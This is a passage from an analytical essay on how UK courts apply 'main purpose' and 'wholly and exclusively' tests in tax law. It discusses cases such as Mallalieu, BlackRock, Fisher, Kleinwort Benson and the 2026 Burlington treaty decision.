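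The barrister could deduct the money she spent on clothes only if she had spent it "wholly and exclusively" for her profession, so even a minor private purpose would defeat the claim. The tribunal found such a purpose, two courts disagreed, and the House of Lords restored the tribunal's finding by four votes to one. Lord Brightman accepted that she had thought only about her profession when she bought the clothes. But she needed something to wear at work and on the way there, and he thought it inescapable that meeting this need was one of her objects, though not a conscious motive.

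Lord Elwyn-Jones dissented. The tribunal had believed her evidence about why she bought the clothes, so in his view it could not attribute to her a purpose she did not have. He regarded warmth and decency as merely incidental benefits. His objection is reasonable if the test is one of subjective intention. The majority may have been influenced by the consequences for other taxpayers, since Lord Brightman noted that the case raised the question whether any self-employed person could deduct the cost of clothes and underwear kept for work.

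Lord Brightman also gave an example of how a private benefit can be an effect of spending rather than a purpose. A medical consultant flies to the south of France to treat a patient who is also a friend, and stays at the friend's house for a week. He can deduct the air fare if he went only to treat the patient, because the pleasant stay was then an unavoidable effect of the journey. He cannot deduct it if the week on the Riviera was any part of his reason for going.

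The private benefit was practically certain in both cases, so certainty cannot explain the different results. It may help to imagine that the benefit fails to appear. The consultant would still have done what he came to do if it rained all week, but the barrister's new dress would hardly have served its purpose if it fell apart on the way to court, even though it was black. The House of Lords did not use this comparison, but it fits both results.

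In *MacKinlay* (1989), an accounting firm asked two partners to move to other offices and paid some of their removal costs, including refitting curtains. The firm wanted the partners where they would be most useful, but the House of Lords refused to let it deduct the payments because they were also meant to give the partners comfortable private homes. Lord Oliver reasoned that some results are so "inevitably and inextricably involved" in an activity that they must be one of its purposes. Most of the later argument about BlackRock concerned this phrase.

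### The BlackRock loans

According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *BlackRock v HMRC* (2024), the American investment group BlackRock agreed in 2009 to buy Barclays Global Investors from the British bank Barclays for about $13.5 billion. BlackRock was to pay about $2.25 billion in cash and $8.5 billion in its own shares for the American part of the business. The accountants Ernst & Young, who advised on where in the group to place debt, suggested buying the American business through a British entity because of Britain's "generous tax regime for interest deductions".

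BlackRock set up three Delaware companies, LLC4, LLC5 and LLC6. LLC4 passed almost all the cash and shares to LLC5, partly in return for $4 billion of loan notes. LLC5 put everything into preference shares in LLC6, and LLC6 bought the American business. LLC5's managers ran it from London, which made it resident in Britain for tax purposes.

LLC4 could have given the money straight to LLC6, but routing it through LLC5 saved tax. LLC5 could deduct the interest on its loans in Britain and owed no British tax on its dividends from LLC6. This left it with losses, which it gave free of charge to BlackRock's other British companies to set against their profits. American tax law ignored the loans because the three companies had chosen to be disregarded for tax.

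The original plan had only two companies, and the British one would have bought the business itself. But American regulators might have objected to a British resident controlling an American bank. BlackRock therefore added a third company and gave LLC4 90 per cent of the votes in LLC6. LLC5 had first claim on dividends of $720 million a year, but it could not make LLC6 pay them.

LLC5's four managers approved the loans at a meeting of about 45 minutes in London on 30 November 2009, the day before the purchase was completed. Nigel Fleming, BlackRock's head of tax for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, advised them to judge whether the deal was good for LLC5 without counting any British tax advantage. The advice was sensible, because LLC5 would give its losses away and gain nothing from the deductions. The chairman, Richard Kushel, later testified that he had no reason to think he had ignored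 this advice. He also said that the deal would have gone ahead even if the tax advantage had disappeared at the last moment, because it was too late to change the structure.

HMRC, the tax authority, refused the deductions under a rule on loans with an "unallowable purpose". The rule applies if the borrower's main purpose, or one of its main purposes, in taking part in the loan was to secure a tax advantage for itself or anyone else. The borrower then loses the part of the deduction attributable to that purpose. Unlike the treaty test, the rule has no separate object-and-purpose condition.

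### Three decisions on the same loans

All three courts found both a tax main purpose and a commercial one, but for different reasons.

| Decision | Why tax was a main purpose | Commercial main purpose? | Interest deductible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-tier Tribunal, 2020 | The tax saving was an inevitable consequence of the loans | Yes | Yes |
| Upper Tribunal, 2022 | LLC5 existed, and borrowed, only because of the tax saving | Yes | No |
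| Court of Appeal, 2024 | The tax saving was why LLC5 borrowed | Yes | No |

The First-tier Tribunal accepted Kushel's evidence that he had not considered tax. But it thought *Mallalieu* required it to look beyond conscious motives, and concluded that the tax advantage was an "inevitable and inextricable consequence" of the loans. Because this consequence was not merely incidental, the tribunal considered it important enough to be a main purpose.

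The Upper Tribunal held that the lower tribunal should have weighed all the evidence instead of relying on one consequence, but found enough other evidence to support the same finding. It considered the board's stated intentions "circumscribed" because the board had followed advice to ignore tax, so they did not show its real purpose. If stated intentions settled the question, tax advisers could defeat the rule by telling directors not to think about tax.

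In the Court of Appeal, Lady Justice Falk found errors in both decisions. Nothing showed that LLC5's board was acting on instructions or could not consider the deal properly, and there was a good reason for the advice to leave tax out. The Upper Tribunal had also blurred the purpose for which BlackRock created LLC5 with LLC5's own purpose in borrowing, which is the one that counts. Falk drew six propositions from the earlier cases:

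1. Except in obvious cases, one has to ask what the person subjectively intended.
2. A purpose is different from an effect, and even an inevitable effect may not be a purpose.
3. Intentions are not limited to conscious motives.
4. A motive is not necessarily a purpose.
5. Some results are so inevitably bound up with an activity that they must be a purpose of it, unless they are merely incidental.
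6. The fact-finding tribunal decides what the purpose was, and cannot do so simply by asking the person who made the decision.

The consultant's trip illustrates the second proposition and the barrister's clothes the fifth. The list gives no way to tell such cases apart, so Falk had to decide whether the tax relief on a loan is more like the trip or the clothes.

### Why an inevitable tax saving was not enough

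A company that borrows £10 million at 5 per cent pays £500,000 a year in interest. If it can deduct the interest at a tax rate of 25 per cent, it saves £125,000 a year in tax. Almost any ordinary business loan produces such a saving, and the amount is seldom trivial. On the First-tier Tribunal's reasoning, every such saving would be a purpose of the loan, and the only remaining question would be whether it was large enough to be a main one.

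Falk did not believe Parliament could have intended this. The unallowable-purpose rule belongs to a set of provisions that expressly grant relief for interest, and directors would naturally consider that relief when deciding how to fund a company. She wrote that "something more is needed" than the inevitable consequence of taking out a loan.

She read Lord Oliver's phrase narrowly, stressing that he had written only of "some" results. The barrister would have had to admit, if asked, that she intended her clothes to keep her warm and decent. Her professional purpose necessarily included that one, because the clothes she wore to court also had to keep her warm and decent. Tax relief on a loan is different because, if Parliament abolished it, a company could still borrow to buy a factory, and the loan would do everything the company needed it to do.

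This reading also gives some protection against a low purpose threshold. The British rule has no object-and-purpose condition, but Falk relied on what Parliament wanted to achieve when she decided what could count as a tax purpose. The British purpose test therefore partly covers what the treaty test addresses in a separate object-and-purpose condition.

### Why did they do it?

The tax saving did not count as a purpose merely because it was inevitable. Lord Justice Nugee suggested at the hearing that one should start by asking why a person did something. Falk accepted that this question does not capture every difference between purpose and motive, but thought it obvious that LLC5 took the loans to obtain a tax advantage.

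She relied on the background to the board meeting. Ernst & Young had proposed a British company for an American business that otherwise had no use for one. The group had then changed the structure to avoid the problems this company would cause. LLC5 had no control over the business it was helping to buy. The money moved as equity at every step in the chain except the one into LLC5, where part of it was debt. The managers knew what the loans were for, and both the briefing before the meeting and the discussion at it had been largely about tax.

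The court could believe Kushel and still reach this conclusion. Whether a deal is good for the company is a separate question from why the company is doing it. The managers had properly left tax out when they considered whether the deal was good for LLC5, but that did not change why LLC5 was doing it. Nugee observed that they had agreed to LLC5's role in a plan, and that tax considerations alone had determined that role.

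The court also gave little weight to the claim that the deal would have gone ahead without the tax saving. That was true only because the managers met after the structure was already in place. Someone who books a flight to see a concert might still fly if the concert were cancelled after the refund deadline, but the purpose of booking was to see the concert. In BlackRock's case, everyone still expected the tax advantage.

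Before the appeal, the law firm RPC argued in *Purpose-based rules* (2022), a comment on the Upper Tribunal's decision, that the tribunals should not be asking such questions at all. In RPC's view, when a company borrows to make a commercial acquisition and then makes it, the acquisition is the obvious purpose of the loan, and the rule is not concerned with why a group chose one company as the buyer or chose debt over equity. RPC also found it strange to hold the effect of a tax relief against taxpayers, since Parliament grants reliefs to change what people do.

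This argument is strong for an ordinary purchaser but fits LLC5 less well, because LLC6 bought the business and could have received the money directly from LLC4. If the acquisition fully explained the $4 billion of loans, one would expect the loans to have contributed something to it. The Court of Appeal found no such contribution, and Falk stressed that her conclusion depended on the particular facts. Other companies that borrow for an acquisition will often consider tax, and that alone does not bring them within the rule.

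### The commercial purpose beside it

HMRC wanted the court to go further and find that tax was the only main purpose. The court refused, because LLC5 expected its dividends to exceed the interest by a comfortable margin and would make very significant profits. Its managers could not properly have approved the loans otherwise. (HMRC's manual describes the expected margin as "small", which is hard to reconcile with the judgment.)

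For the BlackRock group, this profit was a by-product of the tax planning. LLC5's dividends came from another company in the group, and LLC5 had to be able to afford its interest so that HMRC would not reject the loans as excessive. But the rule concerns the borrower's purposes, and for LLC5 the profit was more than a welcome effect, because it was the reason the managers could conclude that the deal was in the company's interests.

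The two findings are in slight tension, because the court used the group's plan to explain why LLC5 borrowed but set the group's view aside when it considered LLC5's profit. This is defensible, since the managers knew about both the plan and the profit and acted on both. The commercial purpose did not help LLC5, however, because the court attributed all the interest to the tax purpose.

### Honest witnesses and unconvincing ones

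Before Kushel, a court had believed another director about the facts but not about the purpose. *Travel Document Service & Ladbroke Group International v Revenue & Customs* (2018), a Court of Appeal case, concerned a scheme in the Ladbrokes betting group. Travel Document Service had long owned a subsidiary for ordinary business reasons. In 2008 it made a contract that led tax law to treat its shares in the subsidiary like a loan. The subsidiary then took on more than £253 million of debt for a nominal payment, its shares lost value, and Travel Document Service claimed the fall as a deductible loss.

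Philip Turner, a director and the group's head of tax, admitted that tax was a main purpose of these steps. But he testified that the company had only ever held the shares for commercial reasons, and HMRC's lawyer did not directly challenge this. Lord Justice Newey saw no need to call him dishonest, because Turner was using "purpose" to mean the company's original and continuing business reason for owning the shares. While the scheme lasted, the company also held them to claim the loss, and that became a main purpose even though nobody had consciously adopted it as a reason for keeping the shares.

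A tribunal can also reject a witness's account of the facts. The Court of Appeal's *AD Bly Groundworks and Civil Engineering Limited & Anor v The Commissioners* (2025) involved a civil engineering company and a travel company that used the same accountants. Each promised its directors future pensions without setting any money aside, and deducted the promised amounts from its taxable profits. The directors said they wanted to motivate key staff while keeping cash in the business. Under the "wholly and exclusively" test, any separate tax purpose would defeat the deductions.

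The evidence did not support this explanation. The directors of the two companies gave almost identical statements, and neither company had taken pensions advice. Their accountants had warned in writing that HMRC might regard the plan as aggressive tax planning. The engineering company's provision for one year was £4,435,180, or 80 per cent of its profits, although the directors had never discussed that figure. The tribunal concluded that providing pensions was at best an incidental aim, and the Court of Appeal upheld its decision.

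In both cases the judges inferred the purpose from what people did, as Australian courts do. But in Britain these acts are evidence of what the company really intended, so someone who could show that a suspicious step had an innocent explanation, even a foolish one, should have a better chance there than in Australia.

### What does "main" add?

A main-purpose rule applies only if the tax saving was an important enough purpose. The usual guide to this is a passage from *Sema*, a case about pension trustees who sold shares back to a company. Part of the price carried a tax credit, and the tax authority tried to cancel the resulting tax advantage. According to Taxation (2003), the trustees eventually won on a different point, because the amount they received was not abnormally large.

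The High Court judge in *Sema*, Mr Justice Lightman, explained that a tax advantage is not a main object if it is merely "icing on the cake". He added that it is not necessarily a main object just because it is a feature of the deal or the taxpayer treated it as a relevant factor, and that it may be an object without being a main one. The table applies this scale to an invented pension fund that receives a similar tax credit when it sells some shares.

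| Importance of the tax credit | What the trustees do |
|---|---|
| Icing on the cake | They have already decided to sell when their accountant mentions the credit |
| A feature of the sale | Their papers describe the credit, but it does not affect the decision |
| A relevant factor | They count the credit when they consider whether the price is fair |
| An object | They delay the sale by a week to keep the credit, but are selling to pay pensions |
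| A main object | They had no plan to sell, and the credit is an important reason for doing so |

The first three rows are fairly easy to tell apart from the last. It is harder to tell an object from a main object. If the trustees delayed the sale by a year instead of a week, a tribunal might well decide that the credit had become a main object, even though the trustees still needed the money for pensions.

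HMRC's lawyer in *Travel Document Service* argued for a much lower threshold, under which "main" meant only "more than trivial". The Court of Appeal rejected this because "main" has a connotation of importance, so a purpose can be more than trivial without being main. The court did not require the tax purpose to be larger than the others, which matches the reading of "main" as important in its own right. Under that reading, the warehouse company with a tax gain of 4 and a commercial gain of 6 has two main purposes.

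The same case shows how the size of a tax saving can matter. The Ladbrokes scheme was meant to save more than £70 million, and Travel Document Service was worth about £280 million. Its lawyer argued that saving £70 million could not be a main purpose for a company of that value, but the First-tier Tribunal disagreed. Newey considered the saving large in absolute terms and relative to the company's value. He thought that if the saving had been small, it might have been arguable whether it was a main purpose of holding the shares.

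No court gives a percentage at which a purpose becomes a main one. The Ladbrokes saving was about a quarter of the company's value, but Newey did not treat a quarter as a minimum or measure tax as a share of all the company's purposes. The BlackRock figures show why a percentage would be difficult to apply. The managers heard that the loans would produce deductions of $50 million to $70 million a year, which would save a fraction of that amount in tax. LLC5 would receive none of that saving and expected up to $720 million a year in dividends before paying its interest, yet saving tax for the group was one of its main purposes.

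In its manual, HMRC tells staff to consider several factors together, including how much attention people paid to the tax advantage, how large it was compared with the commercial benefits, and whether the arrangement would have happened in the same way without it. None of these is decisive. HMRC also quotes an earlier tribunal decision, *Versteegh*, which described the question as one of degree and of significance to the taxpayer.

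A commercial purpose must also be important to count as a main one. In *Kwik-Fit* (2024), a group of companies had £48 million of old losses trapped in a subsidiary that earned too little to use them quickly. The group moved loans to that subsidiary and raised the interest on them, in some cases from almost nothing to 5 percentage points above a market rate. The subsidiary could then use its losses in about three years instead of at least 25, while the borrowers deducted the higher interest. The group said it also wanted to simplify its internal debts and have fewer dormant companies. The Court of Appeal noted that the tribunal had not considered the first aim material, and dismissed the second as "background noise". According to BDO's *Kwik-Fit*, the Supreme Court refused the group permission to appeal.

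### Does this leave too much to the tribunal?

If "main" depends on degree and no court says what degree, the result depends heavily on the tribunal that hears the witnesses. An appeal court can correct the tribunal's errors of law, but can overturn its findings of fact only if no reasonable tribunal could have made them. Taxpayers therefore have limited protection against a tribunal that gives the tax purpose more weight than another would. Tax Journal's *Court of Appeal on Lloyds TSB and 'main object' tests* reports that the leading judgment in the leasing case criticised the use of such tests in tax legislation.

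Comparing BlackRock with *JTI* (2024) supports the objection. In *JTI*, an American group, Joy Global, agreed to buy another American company for $1.1 billion. It set up a British company, lent it $550 million and used it as the buyer. The tribunal found that this company had no commercial purpose in borrowing, and the Court of Appeal saw no sufficient basis for interfering. In BlackRock, LLC5 did have a commercial main purpose. This is surprising, because Joy Global's British company bought the target itself, while LLC5 only held preference shares in the buyer. The two tribunals heard different evidence, which may explain the different outcomes, but those outcomes would have been hard to predict from the structures.

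The courts mainly reply that a test of intention cannot work in any other way. People with identical contracts may have different reasons for signing them, so someone has to hear the evidence and draw inferences from it. Lord Upjohn gave this answer in *Brebner*, where the House of Lords upheld the decision for the taxpayers because the tribunal had considered the evidence and found that obtaining a tax advantage was not a main object.

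The judges also point out that a tribunal may not treat a tax saving as a purpose just because the saving was certain or the taxpayer knew about it. In *Kwik-Fit* the Court of Appeal added that a tribunal must carefully consider the importance of the tax advantage in the context of the legislation. A group does not break the rule merely by using old losses and claiming interest relief as Parliament allows.

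This reply is more convincing about how tribunals should reason than about how much weight they should give to each purpose. In *BlackRock*, the appeal court corrected the reasoning of both tribunals but upheld the finding that tax was a main purpose. When the judges in *Lloyds TSB* suspected that the tribunal had misapplied the main-object test, they sent the question back for it to decide again. Even the limits are not entirely clear. In *AD Bly*, the Court of Appeal mentioned a possible conflict between earlier judgments over whether the "wholly and exclusively" question is purely one of fact, which another panel had recently left unresolved.

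## Does a tax saving count as a purpose when it is only a means to profit?

Hardly anyone saves tax for its own sake. A company that cuts its tax bill by £1 million wants the money to pay dividends, build a factory or survive a bad year. If a tribunal asks its directors why they acted, they can truthfully say they wanted to make a profit.

This answer makes it difficult to apply any purpose threshold to a business. If profit is treated as the only purpose because the tax saving is a means to it, an anti-avoidance rule will almost never apply. But if every tax saving that entered the calculation counts as a purpose, the rule will apply to most large transactions, because competent people work out the tax before they sign. English judges have supported both views. In *Burlington*, the Lehman Brothers case of April 2026, the Court of Appeal could have chosen between them but declined to.

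### A bookmaker moves to Gibraltar

The Fisher family owned a betting business called Stan James, which took many of its bets by telephone. In 1999 British betting duty was 6.75 per cent of the stake, and bookmakers typically added a surcharge of 9 per cent to cover it. Gibraltar charged 1 per cent. About 3 per cent of the company's customers produced more than half of its turnover. They placed 25 to 50 bets a week and would switch to any reputable bookmaker who was cheaper.

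In March 1999 a rival moved its whole telephone business to Gibraltar, and within nine months no major telephone bookmaker remained in Britain. The Fishers' company followed in 2000, selling its telephone business at market value to a Gibraltar company the family also owned. HMRC then charged family members income tax on the Gibraltar company's profits, under a rule about people who transfer assets abroad.

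The rule did not apply if the sale was a genuine commercial transaction and was "not designed for the purpose of avoiding liability to taxation". Under an earlier decision, these words set a main-purpose test. Nobody disputed in the end that the sale was commercial, and the first tribunal found that the family had not been trying to avoid income tax. But betting duty is also a tax, and the tribunal concluded that avoiding it was the main purpose of the sale. The Upper Tribunal disagreed. It thought avoiding the duty was only the means of saving the business, and that competition had effectively forced the family to do what its rivals had done.

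In *HMRC v Fisher* (2021), Lord Justice Newey in the Court of Appeal agreed with the first tribunal. He considered the two aims inseparable, because the family had moved the business "to avoid betting duty and thereby to save the business". He reasoned that almost all taxpayers would escape the rule if they could rely on what they hoped to gain from the avoidance.

Newey's argument shows that a further goal does not cancel a tax purpose. It doesn't show that every means to a goal is a main purpose, and he didn't need to show that, because the first tribunal had found no reason for the sale except avoiding the duty and the benefits that followed. The Upper Tribunal's point about competition has some appeal, but many businesses that plan their taxes have competitors who do the same. A rule that excused people whose rivals had already avoided a tax would stop working once avoidance became common.

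The family eventually won in the UK Supreme Court. In *Commissioners for His Majesty’s Revenue and Customs v Fisher and another* (2023), the court held that the rule applies only to individuals who transfer assets themselves, and here the company had made the transfer. As Moore Kingston Smith's *Supreme Court decision on Transfer of Assets Abroad rules* notes, the ruling did not deal with the motive defence. Later courts can therefore still use Newey's reasoning about means and ends, although the decision it supported was overturned.

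### Stock that made a loss before tax relief

In the opposing authority, a merchant bank, Kleinwort Benson, paid £305,101 in late 1962 for debenture stock, a form of tradable secured loan. The borrower had been in receivership and had paid no interest since 1939. But a court had recently told the receiver to accept an offer for the borrower's assets that would repay the secured lenders in full, including the arrears of interest.

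According to the Court of Appeal of England and Wales in *Burlington*, the bank was due £148,269 in principal and premium and £185,761 in interest. If £71,982 in tax were deducted from the interest, the bank would receive £262,048, which was £43,053 less than it had paid.

The bank still expected a profit, because a dealer in securities could leave such interest out of its accounts when it calculated its taxable income. The accounts then showed a loss of £156,833 on the stock, which the bank could set against its other profits. If that loss saved tax at 38.75 per cent, the rate of the deduction, it reduced the bank's tax by about £60,800 and left the bank about £17,700 better off.

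The tax authority tried to cancel this saving under a rule that applied if a tax advantage was one of the main objects of a transaction. The tribunal of fact found that the tax advantage was a main object. In the Chancery Division's *Commissioners of Inland Revenue v. Kleinwort Benson, Ltd* (1969), Mr Justice Cross ruled for the bank on a different point but said he also disagreed with this finding. The bank had made a single, ordinary purchase. It could pay more than an ordinary taxpayer because it was a dealer, and a charity could have paid just as much because it could reclaim the tax. Cross called it "an abuse of language" to say that such a buyer's object was a tax advantage.

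He compared the bank to a trader who buys goods for £20 and sells them for £30. The trader always intends to deduct the £20, but it would be ridiculous to call the deduction her object. HMRC objected in *Burlington* that the trader would make a profit even without the deduction, whereas the bank would not. Lady Justice Falk replied that the trader also needs the deduction to make a profit. Even at a tax rate of 40 per cent, which was lower than the rates at the time, she would owe £12 on the full £30, more than her £10 profit.

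The bank's figures support this reply. Its gain before tax was £28,929. Tax at 38.75 per cent would leave about £17,700, which is what the bank expected to keep. So the treatment that the tax authority attacked seems only to have ensured that the bank paid tax on its real profit, not on money it had spent to buy the interest.

### The Lehman claim

The purchase in *Burlington* looks similar, but the tax saving came from a treaty exemption rather than the ordinary rules for measuring profit. Lehman Brothers' British arm became insolvent in September 2008. It turned out to have more than enough to repay its creditors, so they were also entitled to interest for the years they had waited. One creditor, SAAD Investments, was a Cayman Islands company that was itself in liquidation. It received its principal of about £142 million in 2016 and was still owed about £90 million in interest.

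In December 2017 a court ruled that the administrators had to withhold tax at 20 per cent from such interest. SAAD could set this tax only against Cayman tax, and that was no use to a company in its position. Its liquidators asked a broker, Jefferies, to find a buyer who would pay more for the claim than the liquidators could expect to collect on it.

Jefferies approached the investment manager of Burlington Loan Management, an Irish company that had been buying Lehman claims since 2011 and had an interest in 443 of them by 2018. Burlington could reclaim the tax under the treaty between Britain and Ireland. The most important factors in the manager's price were how much interest would arrive and when. She wanted a yearly return of 10 per cent, and she had to allow for a pending dispute about the date from which interest ran, which could have reduced the payment by about £10 million. She also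 knew that the liquidators could go to other buyers who would not lose the tax, such as British pension funds or companies with losses to use up.

In March 2018 the liquidators sold the claim to Jefferies for £82.4 million, and Jefferies resold it to Burlington for £83.55 million. The administrators paid out in July. The table compares the purchase with the bank's.

| | Kleinwort Benson | Burlington |
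|---|---|---|
| Price paid | £305,101 | £83.55 million |
| Amount due, before tax | £334,030 | £90.7 million |
| Tax withheld | £71,982 | £18.1 million |
| Cash received | £262,048 | £72.6 million |
| Result without the tax relief | Loss of £43,053 | Loss of about £11 million |
| Result with the tax relief | Gain of about £17,700 | Gain of about £7 million, before Irish tax |

HMRC described the sale as tax arbitrage, and one can see why. The liquidators received £9.8 million more than the £72.6 million they would have collected themselves. Jefferies made £1.15 million and Burlington stood to make £7.15 million. Together these gains come to £18.1 million, exactly the tax that HMRC would have to refund. (The sale also relieved the liquidators of the risk of a smaller payment, so tax was not quite the only thing that changed hands.)

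### Was the exemption a purpose or part of the setting?

Burlington would lose the treaty exemption if a main purpose of anyone concerned with the sale was "to take advantage of" it. The liquidators could not have been aiming at relief under this particular treaty, because they neither knew nor cared who the buyer was when they agreed the terms. By the second appeal, HMRC accepted that the liquidators had no such purpose and argued only about Burlington's purposes.

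The first tribunal found that Burlington's sole purpose was to make a profit. It regarded Burlington's ability to reclaim the tax as an "accepted fact" about any company resident in Ireland, and therefore "merely part of the scenery", the setting in which Burlington made its offer. The Upper Tribunal held that the first tribunal was entitled to take this view.

HMRC made a but-for argument that the refund must have been a main purpose because the whole profit depended on it. It also relied on *Fisher* to argue that wanting a profit did not defeat its case. Almost every commercial transaction aims to make a profit or avoid a loss, so if that aim displaced all others, the rule would hardly ever apply. Burlington relied on Cross's remarks in *Kleinwort Benson*.

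The tribunal's view combines two ideas, and the much stronger one is the distinction between what people aim at and what they already have. A fish merchant who owns a refrigerated lorry can pay more for a distant catch than a merchant without one, and might lose money on the trip if the lorry broke down, but she isn't buying the fish in order to use her lorry. Burlington used its Irish residence in much the same way, having had it long before anyone offered it this claim. A fund that moved to Dublin in order to buy the claim could not make the same argument.

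The other idea, that profit was the *sole* purpose, is open to HMRC's objection. A company that sets up a scheme to avoid tax also does it for profit. If a profit motive were enough to make the tax saving merely part of a calculation, the Fishers should have succeeded with the same argument.

Lord Justice Snowden, who gave the leading judgment, didn't choose. He found the approaches in *Fisher* and *Kleinwort Benson* hard to reconcile, but neither was binding on the very different facts before him. He also acknowledged that the exemption had been an important factor in Burlington's decision. He then assumed, for the sake of argument, that reclaiming the tax was one of its main purposes, because he thought Burlington would win anyway. (He described Newey's remarks in *Fisher* as applying to a stricter version of the motive defence, which failed if avoidance was any purpose at all. Newey was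 in fact discussing the main-purpose version, so the remarks bear more directly on *Burlington* than Snowden's account suggests.)

### What "taking advantage" means

HMRC argued that taking advantage of the exemption simply meant obtaining its benefit. Snowden rejected this, drawing on *Vietjet Aviation Joint Stock Company v FW Aviation (Holdings) 1 Limited* (2025). That case concerned aircraft loans in default. A lender could transfer the loans only to a company that could receive interest from Japan free of withholding tax under a treaty, and an English company had taken them over. The airline argued that the company's group had incorporated it in England to take advantage of the treaty between Britain and Japan, which contains the same anti-abuse wording, and that the company was therefore not entitled to the treaty's relief or to the loans.

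Lord Justice Popplewell held that "taking advantage" means using the treaty contrary to its object and purpose. He gave the example of a parent company with one trading subsidiary in Britain and another in a country without a treaty. If the parent lends through the British subsidiary so that the interest is taxable in Britain, it is doing what the treaty provides for. On the airline's reading, the parent would lose the relief because it had wanted it, and could be taxed twice on the same interest, which the treaty is meant to prevent.

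Snowden applied the same reasoning to Burlington. HMRC wanted to start from the position before the sale, when tax was due on SAAD's interest, and ask who had gained from the change. Snowden thought this illogical for an independent buyer in an open market. He started from the treaty, under which Britain had agreed that interest belonging to an Irish resident would be taxable only in Ireland. The treaty was meant to encourage capital to move between the two countries, not to maximise HMRC's tax revenue, and he considered an Irish company's bidding more because of the exemption "precisely in line" with that aim.

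This sale may have done little for trade between Britain and Ireland, because the interest was already owed and the price went to a company in the Cayman Islands. Snowden treated the payment of the interest to Ireland as the relevant movement of capital, which seems generous given that it was the last payment from an insolvent bank. His conclusion is easier to defend from the wording of the exemption, which covers interest that an Irish resident owns and has no condition about whether the previous owner could have claimed the same relief.

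He contrasted Burlington with a conduit, a company that exists to pass income through a treaty country. SAAD's liquidators could have set up their own Irish subsidiary and sold it the claim for a nominal price. The subsidiary would have reclaimed the tax and paid the full £90.7 million to SAAD as dividends. The liquidators' main purpose would then have been to benefit from Irish residence without being resident in Ireland, and the treaty would have denied the exemption.

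The real sale also gave the liquidators more than half of the tax saving, so the economic difference is smaller than the legal one. But they received it as part of a market price and kept no stake in the money that Lehman's administrators later paid. Burlington bore the risk that the interest would be lower than expected. If courts treated every such price as a disguised conduit, treaty residents would find it difficult to buy debts from anyone with a worse tax position. The first tribunal had warned of an "enormous impact" on the market for second-hand debt.

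### Advantages that lawmakers meant to give

Falk agreed with Snowden but wrote separately, mainly to explain how she understood the two older cases. In her view the answer depends on the source of the advantage. If legislation specifically confers it on people in the taxpayer's position, she reasoned, lawmakers cannot have intended a main-purpose rule to take it away merely because it was part of the economics of a transaction. Otherwise Irish residents could rely on the exemption only when it was too small to matter. She took this to be the point of Cross's examples, whether or not he was right about Kleinwort Benson's own purchase.

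*Fisher* was different because the statute there conferred no such advantage, and its rule was designed to stop people avoiding tax by transferring assets abroad. Falk also stressed the first tribunal's finding that the family had no other reason for the move. She thought that if anyone in *Burlington* resembled the Fishers, it was the seller, which wanted to escape the effect of the withholding tax but was not aiming at the Irish treaty.

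The Fishers' defence supports her distinction because it referred to "avoiding" tax. The House of Lords had earlier defined avoidance as a course of action that conflicts with Parliament's evident intention. Taking up an option that the legislation offers, and accepting the economic consequences, is only mitigation. The Fishers argued that their conduct was mitigation, but the first tribunal held that the betting-duty legislation did not offer bookmakers the option of taking British bets in Gibraltar. So the word "avoiding" allowed that tribunal to consider what Parliament wanted, just as "take advantage" did in the treaty.

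Falk's principle has a limit, because the borrower in *BlackRock* lost a relief for interest that Parliament specifically grants. Even an advantage that lawmakers meant to give can be a main purpose if there is something more than its effect on the price. That extra element may be that the taxpayer put itself, or a company it created, in the position to claim the advantage. BlackRock did this when it added the British borrower, whereas Burlington used a residence it already had.

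Falk did not state this as a test, and it would be too strict as a general rule. In the OECD's example, a shareholder buys an extra 1 per cent to qualify for a lower rate. That shareholder also changes its position to get a treaty benefit, and the OECD allows it.

### What is left for the purpose threshold

In *Burlington*, the court decided that relying on the exemption was consistent with the treaty, so it did not matter whether the buyer wanted the exemption strongly enough to meet the motive threshold. This is close to Lang's view that a treaty benefit depends on the aims of the provision, not the taxpayer's purposes. Weil's *Use still not abuse* welcomes the emphasis on legislative context as reassurance for people who factor treaty relief into the price of ordinary deals.

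The threshold still matters when a benefit is contrary to the treaty's aims but the taxpayer gave the benefit little thought. Suppose a Cayman group moves all its loans to a subsidiary in Dublin because its lending staff now work there, and the subsidiary pays its profits back to the Cayman Islands. Only one loan, a small one, is to a British borrower. The interest on that loan follows the same route as in a conduit, but saving British tax was not one of the main purposes of the transfer, so the group should keep the exemption. Similarly, the indifference of SAAD's liquidators to the treaty was enough to clear them, whatever the treaty's aims were.

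It is less clear whether a taxpayer must know it is abusing the treaty. Popplewell's formula seems to require only that the taxpayer aimed at the benefit, and leaves the court to decide whether obtaining it was contrary to the treaty's object. Snowden sometimes writes as if the purpose itself must conflict with the treaty. The difference would matter to a company that wanted the exemption and honestly but mistakenly thought it was entitled to it.

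Ropes & Gray's *Court of Appeal delivers clarity* predicts that *Burlington* will become an essential reference for the principal purpose test, and perhaps influence how other countries read it. The test's wording may limit that influence. Under the newer test, the question is whether "obtaining" the benefit was a principal purpose, and the treaty's aims are dealt with in a separate exception, so a court cannot avoid the conflict between *Fisher* and *Kleinwort Benson* by interpreting "take advantage". A court could still go straight to the exception, as Snowden in effect did, but the taxpayer would then have to establish that the exception applied, whereas in *Burlington* HMRC had the burden of proof.

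### What a deciding case would need

To settle the conflict, a court would need a case it could not decide on another ground. The rule would have to cover any tax advantage, without a word like "avoiding" that makes the aims of the legislation relevant. The taxpayer would have to want the saving only as a means to profit, and be unable to make a profit without it. It should also be unclear whether Parliament meant people in that position to have the advantage, since otherwise the court could follow Falk and decide on that ground.

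Such a court would first have to decide whether a deliberately chosen means is also a purpose. Newey thought it was, at least where the means and the end are inseparable. The High Court of Australia's account of an "incidental" purpose in *Mills* points the other way, because it includes a purpose that only furthers another. However, the statute in that case expressly excluded incidental purposes.

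If the means is a purpose, the court would then have to decide how much weight it has. Burlington's refund was £18.1 million of the £90.7 million it expected to receive, or about a fifth. By that measure, the tax saving was much less important than the interest itself. But the entire profit depended on the refund, so one could also say that the refund mattered just as much as the profit. HMRC's argument relies on the second measure. It is hard to see how any threshold above the lowest could protect a narrow-margin business under that measure, because a small tax relief can easily make the difference between profit and loss.

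The court would also have to decide how far this is a question of law rather than fact. In both *Fisher* and *Kleinwort Benson* the first tribunal found a tax purpose, while in *Burlington* it found none. If these are findings of fact, *Fisher* and *Burlington* are compatible, and Cross was wrong to substitute his own view. Falk thought that criticism might be fair. But two tribunals could then reach opposite conclusions about the same purchase, and both could be upheld on appeal. HMRC wanted a rule that a tribunal errs in law if it finds that a saving essential to the deal was not one of its purposes.

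Even a clear answer might not settle treaty cases. The parties in *Burlington* had agreed to use English decisions on "main purpose". Snowden and Falk both doubted this was right, since countries around the world use the same treaty wording and may expect it to have one meaning.

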